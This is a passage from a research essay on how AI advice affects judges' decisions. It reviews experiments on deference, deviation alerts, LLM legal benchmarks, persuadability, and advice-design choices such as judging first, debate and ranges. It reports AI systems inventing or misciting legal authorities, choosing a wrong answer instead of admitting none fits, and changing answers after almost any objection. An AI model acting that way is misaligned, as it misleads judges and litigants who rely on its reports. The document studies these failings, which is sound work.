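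Half the participants learned that an experienced judge recommended prison and an AI recommended a suspended sentence. The other half learned the reverse. They all then chose a number from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). If they trusted the judge more than the AI, their answers should have been higher when the judge recommended prison.

Swapping the recommendations made no significant difference in either experiment, but changing the facts did. In the first experiment, participants averaged 3.4 when the husband had abused the defendant and 5.2 when he had not. In *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, Xie (2026) reanalysed the data to check whether the effect of the source was negligible or just hard to detect. The effect was close enough to zero to count as negligible in the first experiment, but the result for the second was inconclusive.

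So these laypeople showed no clear preference for the human judge's advice over the AI's. The experiments do not show how strongly the advice influenced them, because everyone saw two conflicting recommendations and nobody decided without advice. Participants might have given both recommendations a lot of weight, or ignored both. The "AI" was only a sentence in the instructions, with no analysis to read. In the first experiment, more than half of the participants failed at least one attention check and were excluded from the main analysis.

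### When disagreement has a cost

The way a court organises judges' work can also affect how much a recommendation influences them. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored a risk tool, largely for organisational reasons. A court that wanted judges to follow the advice could make it harder to avoid and require them to explain any departure from it.

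China has moved in that direction. In 2020, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance requiring judges to search for similar cases in some situations, such as when the law lacks a clear rule or a court leader requests a search. If a party relies on one of the court's official "guiding cases", judges must state in the judgment whether they followed it and why. The deviation alerts that the court encouraged in 2022 add to the pressure.

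Some Chinese courts also have tools that draft judgments. In 2024, the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court announced a language-model system that helps judges at stages from filing to drafting. A court that combined these measures might give a judge a list of similar cases and a draft that agreed with them, then warn her if she changed the result too much.

An alert can change a judge's ruling without changing her mind. Suppose a judge thinks 24 months is the right sentence, similar cases average 36, and the software alerts her supervisor to any sentence more than 20% below the average, which here means under 28.8 months. She imposes 29 to avoid the alert. The weight of advice is (29 − 24) ÷ (36 − 24), or about 0.42, although she still thinks 24 was right. A researcher who sees only the sentence she imposed can't tell whether she was anchored by the average or avoiding the alert.

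Researchers might be able to tell whether judges are avoiding alerts or being influenced by the similar cases by looking at many sentences together. If judges are avoiding alerts, unusually many sentences should fall just inside the limit and very few just outside it. If the similar cases have persuaded or anchored them, there is no reason for sentences to cluster there. A fall in the overall variation between judges would not show which explanation is right, because either could produce it.

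Pressure to explain departures can have good effects. Ho suggests encouraging Virginia's judges to pause and reconsider when they depart from the score's recommendation, which might help the Black defendants for whom judges rejected lenient recommendations. But if judges have to pause only when they disagree, they won't reconsider a wrong recommendation that matches their first impression. Requiring a pause in a random sample of all cases would avoid this, but it would add work.

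The pressure can also grow over time when software draws its comparisons from recent rulings. The judge who wanted to impose 24 months but imposed 29 adds the longer sentence to the database. If others do the same, the average stays higher than it would have been, and the next judge who searches for similar cases finds fewer rulings to support a shorter sentence.

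## How sound the advice is, and when following it helps

If AI advice is usually right, a judge who follows it will often decide better than she would have alone. Researchers have mostly tested how sound such advice might be by having a language model decide a case by itself, then comparing its answer with the law or with judges' decisions. No judge reads the model's analysis in these tests, so they don't measure how the advice would affect a judge's decision.

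### Models deciding cases alone

The best-known test uses an appeal against a war-crimes conviction. Spamann and Klöhn had already tried four versions of the case on 31 US federal judges. The defendant either regretted the war's violence or publicly mocked the tribunal, and the precedent favoured either upholding or reversing his conviction. The defendant's attitude influenced the judges, although it should have had no bearing on the appeal, and the precedent had no clear effect.

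Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave each version of the case to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's most advanced model, 25 times. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's attitude, the reverse of what the judges did. When the precedent favoured upholding the remorseful defendant's conviction, GPT-4o upheld it every time, while the judges did so about 40% of the time. The published version (2026) adds newer models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also followed precedent and ignored sympathy, though sympathy affected a few others, such as Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

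Posner and Saran concede that no objective standard shows whether GPT-4o or the professional judges decided better, but they reject the conclusion that GPT-4o is the better judge. They argue that law students in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did, and few people think students make better judges than professionals. This argument is inconclusive, since students could be worse at most of a judge's work and still better at applying a precedent. But the precedent in the experiment was only persuasive authority, so a judge who departed from it broke no rule.

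*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more ordinary dispute, a car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 US federal judges. A passenger had suffered $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and similar harm. Nebraska law would let her recover all of it, while Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and the judge had to choose which state's law applied. In some versions the court sat in Wyoming, which has a clear rule that the law of the state where the accident happened applies. In the others it sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that to mean the state where the driver and passenger both lived.

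By this measure, the judges followed the law 52% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5, while GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason step by step, followed it 50% of the time.

The 52% figure understates how well the judges did. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's test has only one right answer, and in the four Wyoming versions, where the rule is clear, the judges followed it about 77% of the time on average. Their departures from the law also had a pattern, since they applied the Kansas cap less often than the law required (in 31% of decisions rather than 46%), perhaps because they thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation. They also had 50 minutes and no clerk. GPT-5's perfect score comes from 25 repetitions of eight versions of a single problem, so it is weak evidence of how GPT-5 would do in other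 areas of law.

Strict rule-following may be useful in an adviser even if it is a flaw in a judge. The judge in the deposit case wants to know what the statute and the precedent require, and she can decide for herself whether the tenant's email justifies a different result. But the more she defers to the advice, the less of her own judgment she adds.

No rule determines a single correct sentence for a case, so *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) uses judges' average sentence as its benchmark. It compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were.

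This test is easy to pass. Suppose three judges impose sentences of 2, 4 and 9 years, an average of 5. Their sentences are 3, 1 and 4 years from that average, a mean distance of about 2.7 years. A program that printed "6 years" without reading the file would be only 1 year away. If judges as a group punish a crime too harshly, a model that stays close to their average does too. The result is therefore better evidence that models are consistent than that they are right.

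AI models did less well on other tests. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), 23 models answered 74 questions on magistrate-level tasks, and the best of them, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 6.97 out of 10. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) includes 47 questions on whether evidence counts as hearsay (roughly, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true). GPT-5.4 got 85.1% right and Claude Opus 4.7 got 83.0%, while a program built on explicit rules, like the expert systems of the 1980s, got 95.7%. GPT-5.4 was only five questions behind the program, a gap that could be due to chance. Even so, a court applying a well-defined legal test may be better off with a program whose steps a judge can trace.

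### Invented and misread authorities

A model can reach the right conclusion but cite the wrong law for it. This matters a good deal to a judge because the citations are the easiest part of the advice to check.

AI legal research tools now do fairly well against lawyers. Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested ChatGPT and three specialist products on 200 questions about American law in July 2025. Blind graders found 78% to 81% of their answers accurate. On an overall score that also counted sources and clarity, the AI tools got 74% to 78%, and lawyers working without AI got 69%. The lawyers wrote shorter answers, which may have lowered their score. Scores fell by 14 points on average on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction.

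Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders are missing from the comparison. The best-known test of their products, *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh, Surani, Dahl and colleagues (2025), is older. It found that LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of queries accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) rightly cautions that these were earlier versions. It also reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, Westlaw's newer tool.

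Newer models do not always invent fewer cases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were false for the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. The newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, so checking takes longer. These rates count only cases that don't exist or carry the wrong name, not real cases that a model misread.

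Software can help with the checking, but not reliably. The best system that Liu and colleagues tested, built on GPT-5, caught 84.4% of the errors they planted in legal briefs. Its other reported score implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

Language models invent sources less often when they are given real ones to cite. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose which academic papers to cite from records they were given, and no model invented more than about 1.2% of its citations in the first round. But a model can still choose a real source that doesn't support the point.

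Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested what language models do when the right source is missing. Each of the 5,314 excerpts from American judgments cites a case, and the model must choose from a list the statement of what that case decided, or answer that none fits. In 1,670 excerpts, Demir had replaced the correct statement with a similar one from another case. The six models tested still chose a statement in many of those excerpts, from 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for GPT-4o-mini, a much older model. All six were low-cost models, and those that could reason step by step ran on low settings, so a court's own tool might do better.

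The same thing could happen in the deposit case. If the search misses the appeal decision on inventories, a cautious system would report that it had found no binding authority, while one that behaved like most of Demir's models would present the closest case it had.

Courts already see both kinds of mistake. Demir cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving false AI output, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203, someone cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. Lawyers and litigants made most of these errors, and the count depends on how closely courts check. Misused authorities are more worrying for a judge who checks footnotes quickly, because each footnote leads to a real case.

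### Skilled advocates and irrelevant facts

AI advice usually draws on the parties' arguments, so a party who argues well may sway the advice before the judge reads anything. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this on 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. Four AI advocates of differing ability wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty AI judges (some the same model with different settings) then decided the cases in 24,000 trials.

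Advocates were randomly assigned to sides, so each would have won about half the time if the quality of the argument made no difference. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of trials, depending on the AI judge. When the judges were the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the figure was roughly 60% to 63%. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the strongest won between 63% and over 90% of trials.

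A judge should be open to argument, so some of this effect is probably legitimate. When Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case, that advocate beat the same advocate without the summary in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. Legal content therefore seems to have some influence. The effect of order is harder to excuse. Reversing the order of the same two parties and arguments changed the winner in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 58% for GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting. Choosing at random would have changed the winner about half the time. GPT-5-nano had also appeared the least persuadable model in the main experiment, apparently because it could hardly tell a strong argument from a weak one.

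Nobody knows whether human judges would do better. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) notes that finding out would require running the same experiment on judges. The appeals were also hard ones that had divided experienced judges, and a skilled advocate should have less effect on a routine case.

An AI adviser that is easily persuaded can pass one side's argument to the judge as neutral analysis, a danger that persuadable judges don't pose. Suppose the landlord in the deposit case has a good lawyer and the tenant has none. If the AI's memo adopts the lawyer's argument, the judge won't read it as one side's case. In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, Suttle warns that even a model that only prepares the analysis influences what its users decide.

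The judge may try to test the memo by objecting to it. Suttle and Lillis ran a version of this test, and the results varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% of trials when it read an argument for the other side afresh, and in 55% when such an argument came as a reply to its own earlier answer. For GPT-5.1 the figures were 17% and 11%. A change of answer may therefore reflect the strength of the judge's objection, or the model may change its answer after almost any objection. She would learn more by putting both arguments to the model in a new conversation.

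Facts about the parties can also affect a model's answer. Sierra Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models from 2025, running each version of a story ten times. The models rated a student's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale if a classmate had broken her iPad, compared with 0.5 points for people in earlier research. In a discrimination case, they awarded about 1.6 to 3.1 times as much against a prestigious company as against an ordinary one, compared with 3 times for people. The models overrated victims at least as much as people do, but most gave less weight to prestige.

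The variation between runs may matter more than either bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards against the company ranged from $20 million to $325 million. A judge who asks once sees only one of those figures, can't tell how unusual it is, and could anchor her own award to it.

### When following the advice helps

How much a judge gains from imperfect advice depends on when she follows it. Suppose every case has one right answer and one wrong one, a judge alone is right in 80% of cases, the AI is right in 85%, and their errors are independent. All the figures here are invented.

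| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone right | 68% | 12% |
| Judge alone wrong | 17% | 3% |

The advice can change the outcome only in the 29% of cases where judge and AI disagree. Let *a* be the share of disagreements in which she switches when the AI is right, and *b* the share in which she switches when it is wrong. Switching repairs her mistake in the first kind of case and spoils a correct decision in the second, so:

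accuracy with advice = 0.80 + 0.17*a* − 0.12*b*

| How the judge uses the advice | *a* | *b* | Disagreements in which she switches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 0 | 0% | 80% |
| Always follows it | 1 | 1 | 100% | 85% |
| Switches mostly when it is right | 0.7 | 0.2 | 49% | 89.5% |
| Switches mostly when it is wrong | 0.4 | 0.8 | 57% | 77.2% |

A judge's ability to tell good advice from bad matters more than how much she relies on it. The last two judges rely on the advice to a similar extent, but one does better than either she or the AI could alone, while the other would have done better without reading the memo. A court that counted only how often its judges followed the advice could hardly tell the two apart.

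Even a judge who can't tell good advice from bad becomes slightly more accurate here, because the AI is right in most of the disagreements. When *a* and *b* are equal, her accuracy is 0.80 + 0.05*a*. For a judge who is right 90% of the time, the formula becomes 0.90 + 0.085*a* − 0.135*b*, and following the same advice indiscriminately lowers her accuracy by up to five percentage points. The same tool can therefore help a court's less accurate judges while making its most accurate judges worse.

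The most generous of these assumptions is that the judge's and the AI's errors are independent. Both may make the same mistake because they use the same database or read the same misleading brief. Suppose both are wrong in 10% of cases instead of 3%, while each is still right as often as before. The formula is then 0.80 + 0.10*a* − 0.05*b*, and the judge with *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.2 is right in 86% of cases instead of 89.5%. Agreement between judge and AI is also less reassuring, because they are right in 88% of the cases where they agree, compared with 96% if their errors are independent.

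We can't estimate *a* and *b* from tests of models deciding alone. The Dane County trial offers a discouraging hint, since the judge there got no better at choosing which recommendations to override. A judge with *b* = 0.8 is also plausible, because advice is likely to be worst where the law is obscure, which is where she is least able to spot a mistake. For example, a memo that leaves out the decisive precedent may look as convincing as one that includes it.

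A reliable warning would lower *b*. Demir tried pairing the best language model with a different kind of model, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. Accepting only the answers both models agreed on halved the number of wrong citations. A person reviewed the rest, which used some of the time the tool was meant to save.

### Cases with no agreed answer

The calculation also assumes that each case has a right answer. The 15 split appeals, in which experienced judges read the same law and disagreed, show that some cases don't. For those cases, "85% accurate" has no clear meaning, and a confident recommendation misleads the judge even if its conclusion is defensible.

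*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that asking a model for the ordinary meaning of a word, as Judge Newsom did with "landscaping", assumes that the word has one and that a good enough model can supply it. A judge would normally compare several plausible meanings, consider the policy behind each and explain her choice. The paper warns that if the model returns only one meaning, she may not notice that she had a choice.

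*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) shows how models can hide a disagreement between people. Three trained examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 answers from a Thai bar-exam study. The marking rules did not cover one point, and the examiners split two to one between coherent readings. On the disputed marks, 22 of the 26 models gave marks in or near the majority's range. Only one came close to the minority's, and it did not do so consistently. A court that consulted all 26 models would have found near-agreement on a question that divided the examiners.

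For these cases, useful advice would present the question as open and give the best argument for each answer. Its quality depends on whether it states each argument fairly, and a test that marks only the final answer cannot measure that.

### Shared errors and future precedents

When many courts use the same system, one misreading can affect every case at once, as the comparison with law clerks showed. Measuring accuracy in a single courtroom also misses this risk. Buying from different vendors may not remove it. The models in the Thai study came from many developers, and in one example that Demir prints, all six language models chose the same wrong statement. A second model's agreement is weak confirmation if both tend to make the same mistakes.

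The rulings that judges make with AI advice become material for later advice. Suppose no higher court has decided whether a tenant's letter can replace an inventory, and 60% of judges would say yes without advice. A new system shows each judge the previous year's rulings. Judges who would say yes still do, and each judge who would say no switches with a probability equal to the previous year's share of yes rulings. In the first year, the share saying yes rises to 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60, or 84%. It reaches 94% in the second year and 97% in the third. By then a lawyer searching past rulings would think the question settled, although 40% of judges would still say no without advice.

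Common-law courts have always followed earlier rulings, largely for the sake of consistency. If the 60% were right, the minority's conversion would also correct mistakes. But a long line of decisions normally carries weight partly because many judges considered the question and reached the same answer. Here, 37 of every 97 rulings for the majority view come from judges who deferred to the number of earlier rulings. Unless the database records this, a later judge will give those 37 rulings more weight than they deserve.

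A mistake can also become harder to catch once it enters a judgment. Suppose an AI memo misreads the appeal decision as saying that a tenant's letter always replaces an inventory, and a judge repeats this in her ruling. If a later AI memo cites her ruling for that rule, an ordinary citation check would pass it, because the ruling is real and does state the rule. Someone would have to read the appeal decision itself to find the error.

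## How to design advice that leaves the decision to the judge

A court that gives its judges AI advice must decide when they see it, what it contains, how it looks on the page, and what they must do before and after reading it. Researchers have tested some of these choices, but mostly on members of the public, and the advice was rarely legal analysis. Only one of the studies below observed real judges.

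### Judging before reading the advice

If a judge reads the AI's advice before the case file, she may notice what fits the advice and skim what doesn't. A judgment-first order has her form her own view before she sees it, so the advice can't affect how she first reads the file.

Agudo and colleagues tested this order in two experiments. In the first, 150 Spanish laypeople judged three invented criminal cases. Each case came with seven witness statements, all pointing towards guilt or all towards innocence. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Half the participants saw the rating, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgment. The other half gave their own judgment first, then saw the rating and confirmed or modified it. Everyone chose a high, medium or low probability of guilt, and only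 the answer that matched the witnesses counted as correct.

When the AI was wrong, 66.2% of the people who had not yet seen its rating judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had. When the AI was right, 63.2% of the people who saw its rating first judged both cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those judging alone.

The people who judged first then saw the wrong rating too, and only 43.2% of them gave the correct answer when they had to confirm or modify it. That was not significantly better than the 34.2% in the other group. Of the 74 who judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the wrong rating and 32 were correct, so the other 32 must have settled on "medium". Some had probably chosen "medium" from the start, but the number of correct answers fell from 49 to 32. Many people seem to have rejected the rating but still shifted their answers towards it, which looks more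 like anchoring than automation bias.

The second experiment had 260 Spanish-speaking participants, nine cases (three with wrong advice), clearer witness statements and a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses indicated innocence and the AI indicated guilt, people who had seen the rating put the probability of guilt at 28 on average, compared with 18 for those who had not seen it. When the witnesses indicated guilt and the AI indicated innocence, the averages were 71 and 80. Correct advice no longer made a significant difference. People who judged first again lost their advantage once they saw the rating. In that group, 31.3% were right in all three cases with wrong advice, compared with 29.5% of the others. The answers in these cases were meant to be obvious, and the advice contained no reasons. Judges have more training than these participants, but they also face harder cases and more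 persuasive advice.

Other experiments are more favourable to having people judge before they see the advice. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) had 1,156 laypeople predict whether real defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. A risk score predicted this better than people did alone. People who saw the score straight away closed 46% of that gap in accuracy, while people who made their own prediction before seeing the score and revising it closed 60%. Judging first also reduced racial bias. People who saw the score straight away predicted higher risk than the score for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones, a difference of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points among people who judged first.

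About two-thirds of the judgment-first group's improvement already appeared in the predictions people made before seeing the defendant's score. They had apparently learned from the scores in earlier cases. So a judge who has read two hundred memos may be influenced by them when she opens the next file, even before she reads the advice on it. People could not reliably tell how accurate the score was, or how accurate they were themselves, in any version of the experiment.

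It is also unclear whether the benefit comes from committing to an answer or from slowing down. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 laypeople to find and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time offered suggestions. Some people had to answer first, some waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some had to click a button to see it. These three designs reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, and did not differ significantly from one another. But when the suggestion was wrong, only 27% of people using these designs found the right ingredient, compared with 49% of people who had no AI. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best, so judges may resist such designs.

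Committing to an answer can make people too slow to accept good advice. In the laboratory experiment mentioned earlier, from *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019), 103 laypeople changed only 7.6% of their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice. They had already agreed with the advice in 72% of cases, so they usually had no reason to change. When they disagreed, they switched to the advice 23% of the time (340 of 1,458 disagreements). Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, while the algorithm alone was right in 68% of cases. Judging by these figures, roughly 230 of their 390 changes corrected a mistake and 160 introduced one.

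Having the judge decide before she sees the AI's advice therefore ensures that she has thought the case through herself, and it leaves a record of how much she later changed her decision. It does not protect her final ruling, because wrong advice may do nearly as much harm if she reads it after deciding as if she reads it before. Agudo and colleagues similarly suggest that the human decide first, the AI serve only as a second opinion, and a third party examine any disagreement.

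### Leaving out the suggested outcome

Advice that contains no figure and names no winner gives the judge no conclusion to anchor on. The best evidence for leaving out a recommended outcome comes from bail hearings. Albright (2024) studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases.

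This effect comes from the recommendation itself, separately from the prediction behind it. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* explains that a prediction estimates a risk, while a recommendation turns the estimate into an action, such as setting money bail for one group and not for another. Albright's results fit the idea that recommendations protect judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the judge can point out that she followed the recommendation. A list of precedents doesn't offer this protection. The judge in the deposit case has less to fear, though she might still want to be able to say that her decision matched the system's advice.

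An outcome suggestion can also change how much evidence people require. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 laypeople sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, some got tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation, and some worked alone. The researchers measured each person's threshold for saying yes:

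threshold = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is how often someone says yes when the theme is present, and the false-alarm rate is how often they say yes when it is absent. The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A person with a lower threshold says yes on weaker evidence.

The threshold was about 1.16 without AI. A recommendation lowered it by 0.19, and one with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. For someone moderately good at the task (a difference of 1 between the z values of the hit and false-alarm rates), a fall of 0.34 would raise the hit rate from 25% to 37% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 9%. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so a court that monitored only accuracy would not notice the change. In a criminal trial, the lower threshold would resemble a lower standard of proof.

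People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as people working alone. They took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who got a plain recommendation. Knowing more about the task made people better at it but did not stop their threshold from shifting, which is a reason to doubt that legal experience would stop a judge's from shifting.

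Leaving a recommended outcome out of the advice doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, had laypeople estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Evidence for and against, without a recommendation, did not improve their estimates, and most people engaged with it only superficially. In an experiment on house prices by Le and colleagues, which Kornowicz reviews, this approach led to better decisions and took no extra time. One difference is that Le and colleagues displayed some evidence from the start, while Kornowicz put it behind buttons. A court that leaves out the recommendation should probably show the judge some precedents from the start.

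The main drawback for a judge is that she loses a possible warning. If she has misread the statute and the system has not, seeing "repay £1,800" would at least alert her to the disagreement. The remaining advice can still favour one side through its choice of sources and emphasis.

### Arguing both sides

A system can also present the best case for each party. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 68 laypeople with strong views about Covid-19. Participants first recorded whether they thought a factual claim was true. They then questioned either one language model, which argued for an answer chosen at random, or two models that argued against each other. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% among participants who questioned two models and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% among those who questioned one.

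The sessions with one model show that recording a first view can be weak protection. Only 49.3% of people who started out right were still right after the model argued for the wrong answer, while 74.7% of those who started out wrong switched when it argued for the right one. The earlier calculation used invented values for *a* and *b*, the rates at which people switch to right and wrong advice. These results give estimates of about 0.75 for *a* and 0.51 for *b*. At those rates, the judge in that calculation, who was right in 80% of cases and had an adviser that was right in 85%, would improve to 0.80 + 0.17 × 0.75 − 0.12 × 0.51, or 86.6%. But in the experiment, where the model was wrong half the time, people who disagreed with it lost 71 correct answers and gained 62.

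*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on little-known topics in science and technology. Debate raised laypeople's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser barely changed it. The researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief, which left a lot of room for improvement.

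Each claim in these experiments had a right answer, and one model always argued for it. Legal questions are often different. If the appeal decision clearly covers the deposit case, giving the landlord and the tenant equal space would make a settled question look open, so the system should be able to write "no binding authority supports this argument" above one side's case.

Two arguments of equal length may not be equally persuasive either. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models argue more persuasively for the position they already favour. A system that leans towards tenants could therefore sway the judge even if it gave each side 300 words. Earlier research also found that replying second can give an advantage, so Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously.

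Suttle and Lillis distinguish between winning by raising a point the other side missed, which gives the judge something new to consider, and winning by presenting the same points more convincingly, which does not. A court wants only the first kind of advantage, so its system could look for every legal point that helps each party and write them all up in the same plain format, with one sentence each for the point, the authority and the best reply. Nobody seems to have tested this on judges. It would also make the advice longer, and the sessions in Rahman and colleagues' experiment took about 11 minutes for a single claim.

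### The strongest contrary precedent

If the system knows the judge's provisional view, it can show her the best authority against that view, which she would then have to deal with. Suppose she thinks the tenant's email can substitute for an inventory. The system would return the appeal decision holding that a landlord without an inventory must repay the deposit. If she thought the opposite, it would return the trial court's decision that accepted a letter as a substitute.

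In the closest experiment, reported in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a language model played devil's advocate while groups made a decision. One junior member said it made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Participants described the model's effect on the outcome as subtle, and some doubted that it was worth the effort.

A system that always challenges the judge can talk her out of a correct decision. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, half of the people who had been right abandoned their answers when a single adviser who always disagreed contradicted them. If the judge is right in 80% of cases, 80% of the system's challenges will be to a correct view. The system should therefore show the contrary precedent together with the best reason for distinguishing it, and tell the judge that it runs this check in every case. Otherwise, she may take the challenge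 as a sign that she has made a mistake.

### Ranges and stated doubts

When the advice must include a sum, it could give a range. In the earlier example, any deduction from £300 to £700 was reasonable, and a recommendation of £600 moved the judge from £400 to £500. If the advice had been "£300 to £700", her £400 would have been within the range, and she would have had no reason to change it. A judge who had started at £1,200 would still have learned that her figure was well above what the evidence supports.

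None of the experiments here tested this argument. The judge might drift towards the middle of the range, which is also £500. Either end could act as an anchor, and a party might treat the top figure, £700, as an entitlement. A range also does less for consistency than a single figure, because judges can still differ within it. The range should at least come from the evidence, such as repair quotes and the floor's age, because a range drawn from past awards is a forecast of the award.

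Warning people that advice may be wrong has helped little in experiments. One version of Buçinca and colleagues' system displayed its confidence as a percentage when that confidence was low. People who saw the percentage did not do significantly better than people who got only an explanation. *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* tested warnings like those Wisconsin's Supreme Court requires for risk scores. They had little effect, even when they were written in plain language and stated the tool's low accuracy. Participants became significantly less likely to follow the advice only when the researchers combined strong graphic warnings with feedback and a reward for accuracy. This backfired, because participants turned away from the better advice.

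A confidence figure also has to be accurate to be useful. About 70% of the answers that a system rates as 70% certain should turn out to be right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies of risk scores report whether the scores meet this standard, and nobody could check it for a legal question without an agreed answer. It would probably help the judge more to know why the system is unsure, though this too is untested. She would know what to look for if the system wrote "I found no appeal decision about a tenant who had confirmed the flat's condition in writing", but not if it wrote only "72% confident".

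### Highlights, links and labels

The form of the advice can matter even when its content stays the same. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), 206 law students read legal complaints, looked for particular passages and assessed how good the complaints were. Some students saw passages that an AI had highlighted, some got a one-sentence AI summary, some got both and some got neither. Highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality. Summaries alone made no difference. Students who got both were faster than those without help, but slower than those who got only highlighting.

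Highlighting keeps the reader in the original document, where she can see the sentences around each marked passage. A summary is extra text for her to read and, if she is careful, to check. The summaries in the study were only one sentence long, though, and a good two-page summary of a 300-page file might well save time. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, and their partner company was already using the AI model commercially.

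What the system highlights also matters. Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier test in which two trained reviewers checked AI summaries of complaints. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the summary cut their time from 148 to 83 seconds per complaint, but highlighting the words that reappeared in the summary saved no time. In the deposit case, a system that highlighted the landlord's photographs but not the tenant's email could steer the judge, just as a bad summary could. The students were not deciding who should win, so the experiment can't show whether highlighting steers people. A court could reduce the risk by having the system highlight passages that help either party, using the same colour for both.

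Links to source passages let the judge check a claim, but only if she follows them. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people treat explanations as a general sign of competence, so merely seeing one can increase their trust. A page full of links could likewise increase a judge's trust even if she opens none of them. Printing the decisive passage beside the claim, with the paragraphs before and after it, would be safer because she wouldn't need to click.

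Labels could separate binding from persuasive authority, as the tags in *LawCompass* partly do. The label has to depend on the reader's court, because the appeal decision binds this judge but would not bind a higher court. It should also leave room for distinguishing the precedent. "Binding if the facts are not materially different" directs her to the email, whereas "binding" alone might lead her to stop looking too early. None of the experiments covered here measured whether such labels change how judges read or decide. Labels are still useful because they supply a fact she needs and could otherwise miss, and they take little time to read, though a wrong label would do more damage than no label.

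### Locked notes and reasons for agreeing

The software described earlier, which hides the advice until the judge enters a provisional view, could also prevent her from rewriting her note. In the deposit case, the note could contain her proposed order, the amount of any deduction, the deciding reason and the point she is least sure of. Writing it would take perhaps ten minutes once she has read the file.

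Asking for a reason makes it harder for a judge in a hurry to type only "tenant wins" before opening the advice. Writing the note may also make her defend her first impression, as the participants in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment may have done. Recording her main doubt might make her less defensive, because if she later changed her mind, she would be resolving a doubt she had already raised.

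After reading the advice, the judge should have to explain why she agrees with it or departs from it. If only departures require reasons, agreeing is less work. Green and Chen tested a mild version of this imbalance by entering the risk score as the default answer, which people could change. The accuracy of people given the default did not differ significantly from that of people who only saw the score, but changing the default didn't require them to write anything. Rewards seem to matter more. When Grgić-Hlača and colleagues paid people for accurate predictions, the advice influenced them no more than before, but it influenced people more when they were paid for following it, though each group had only 20 people.

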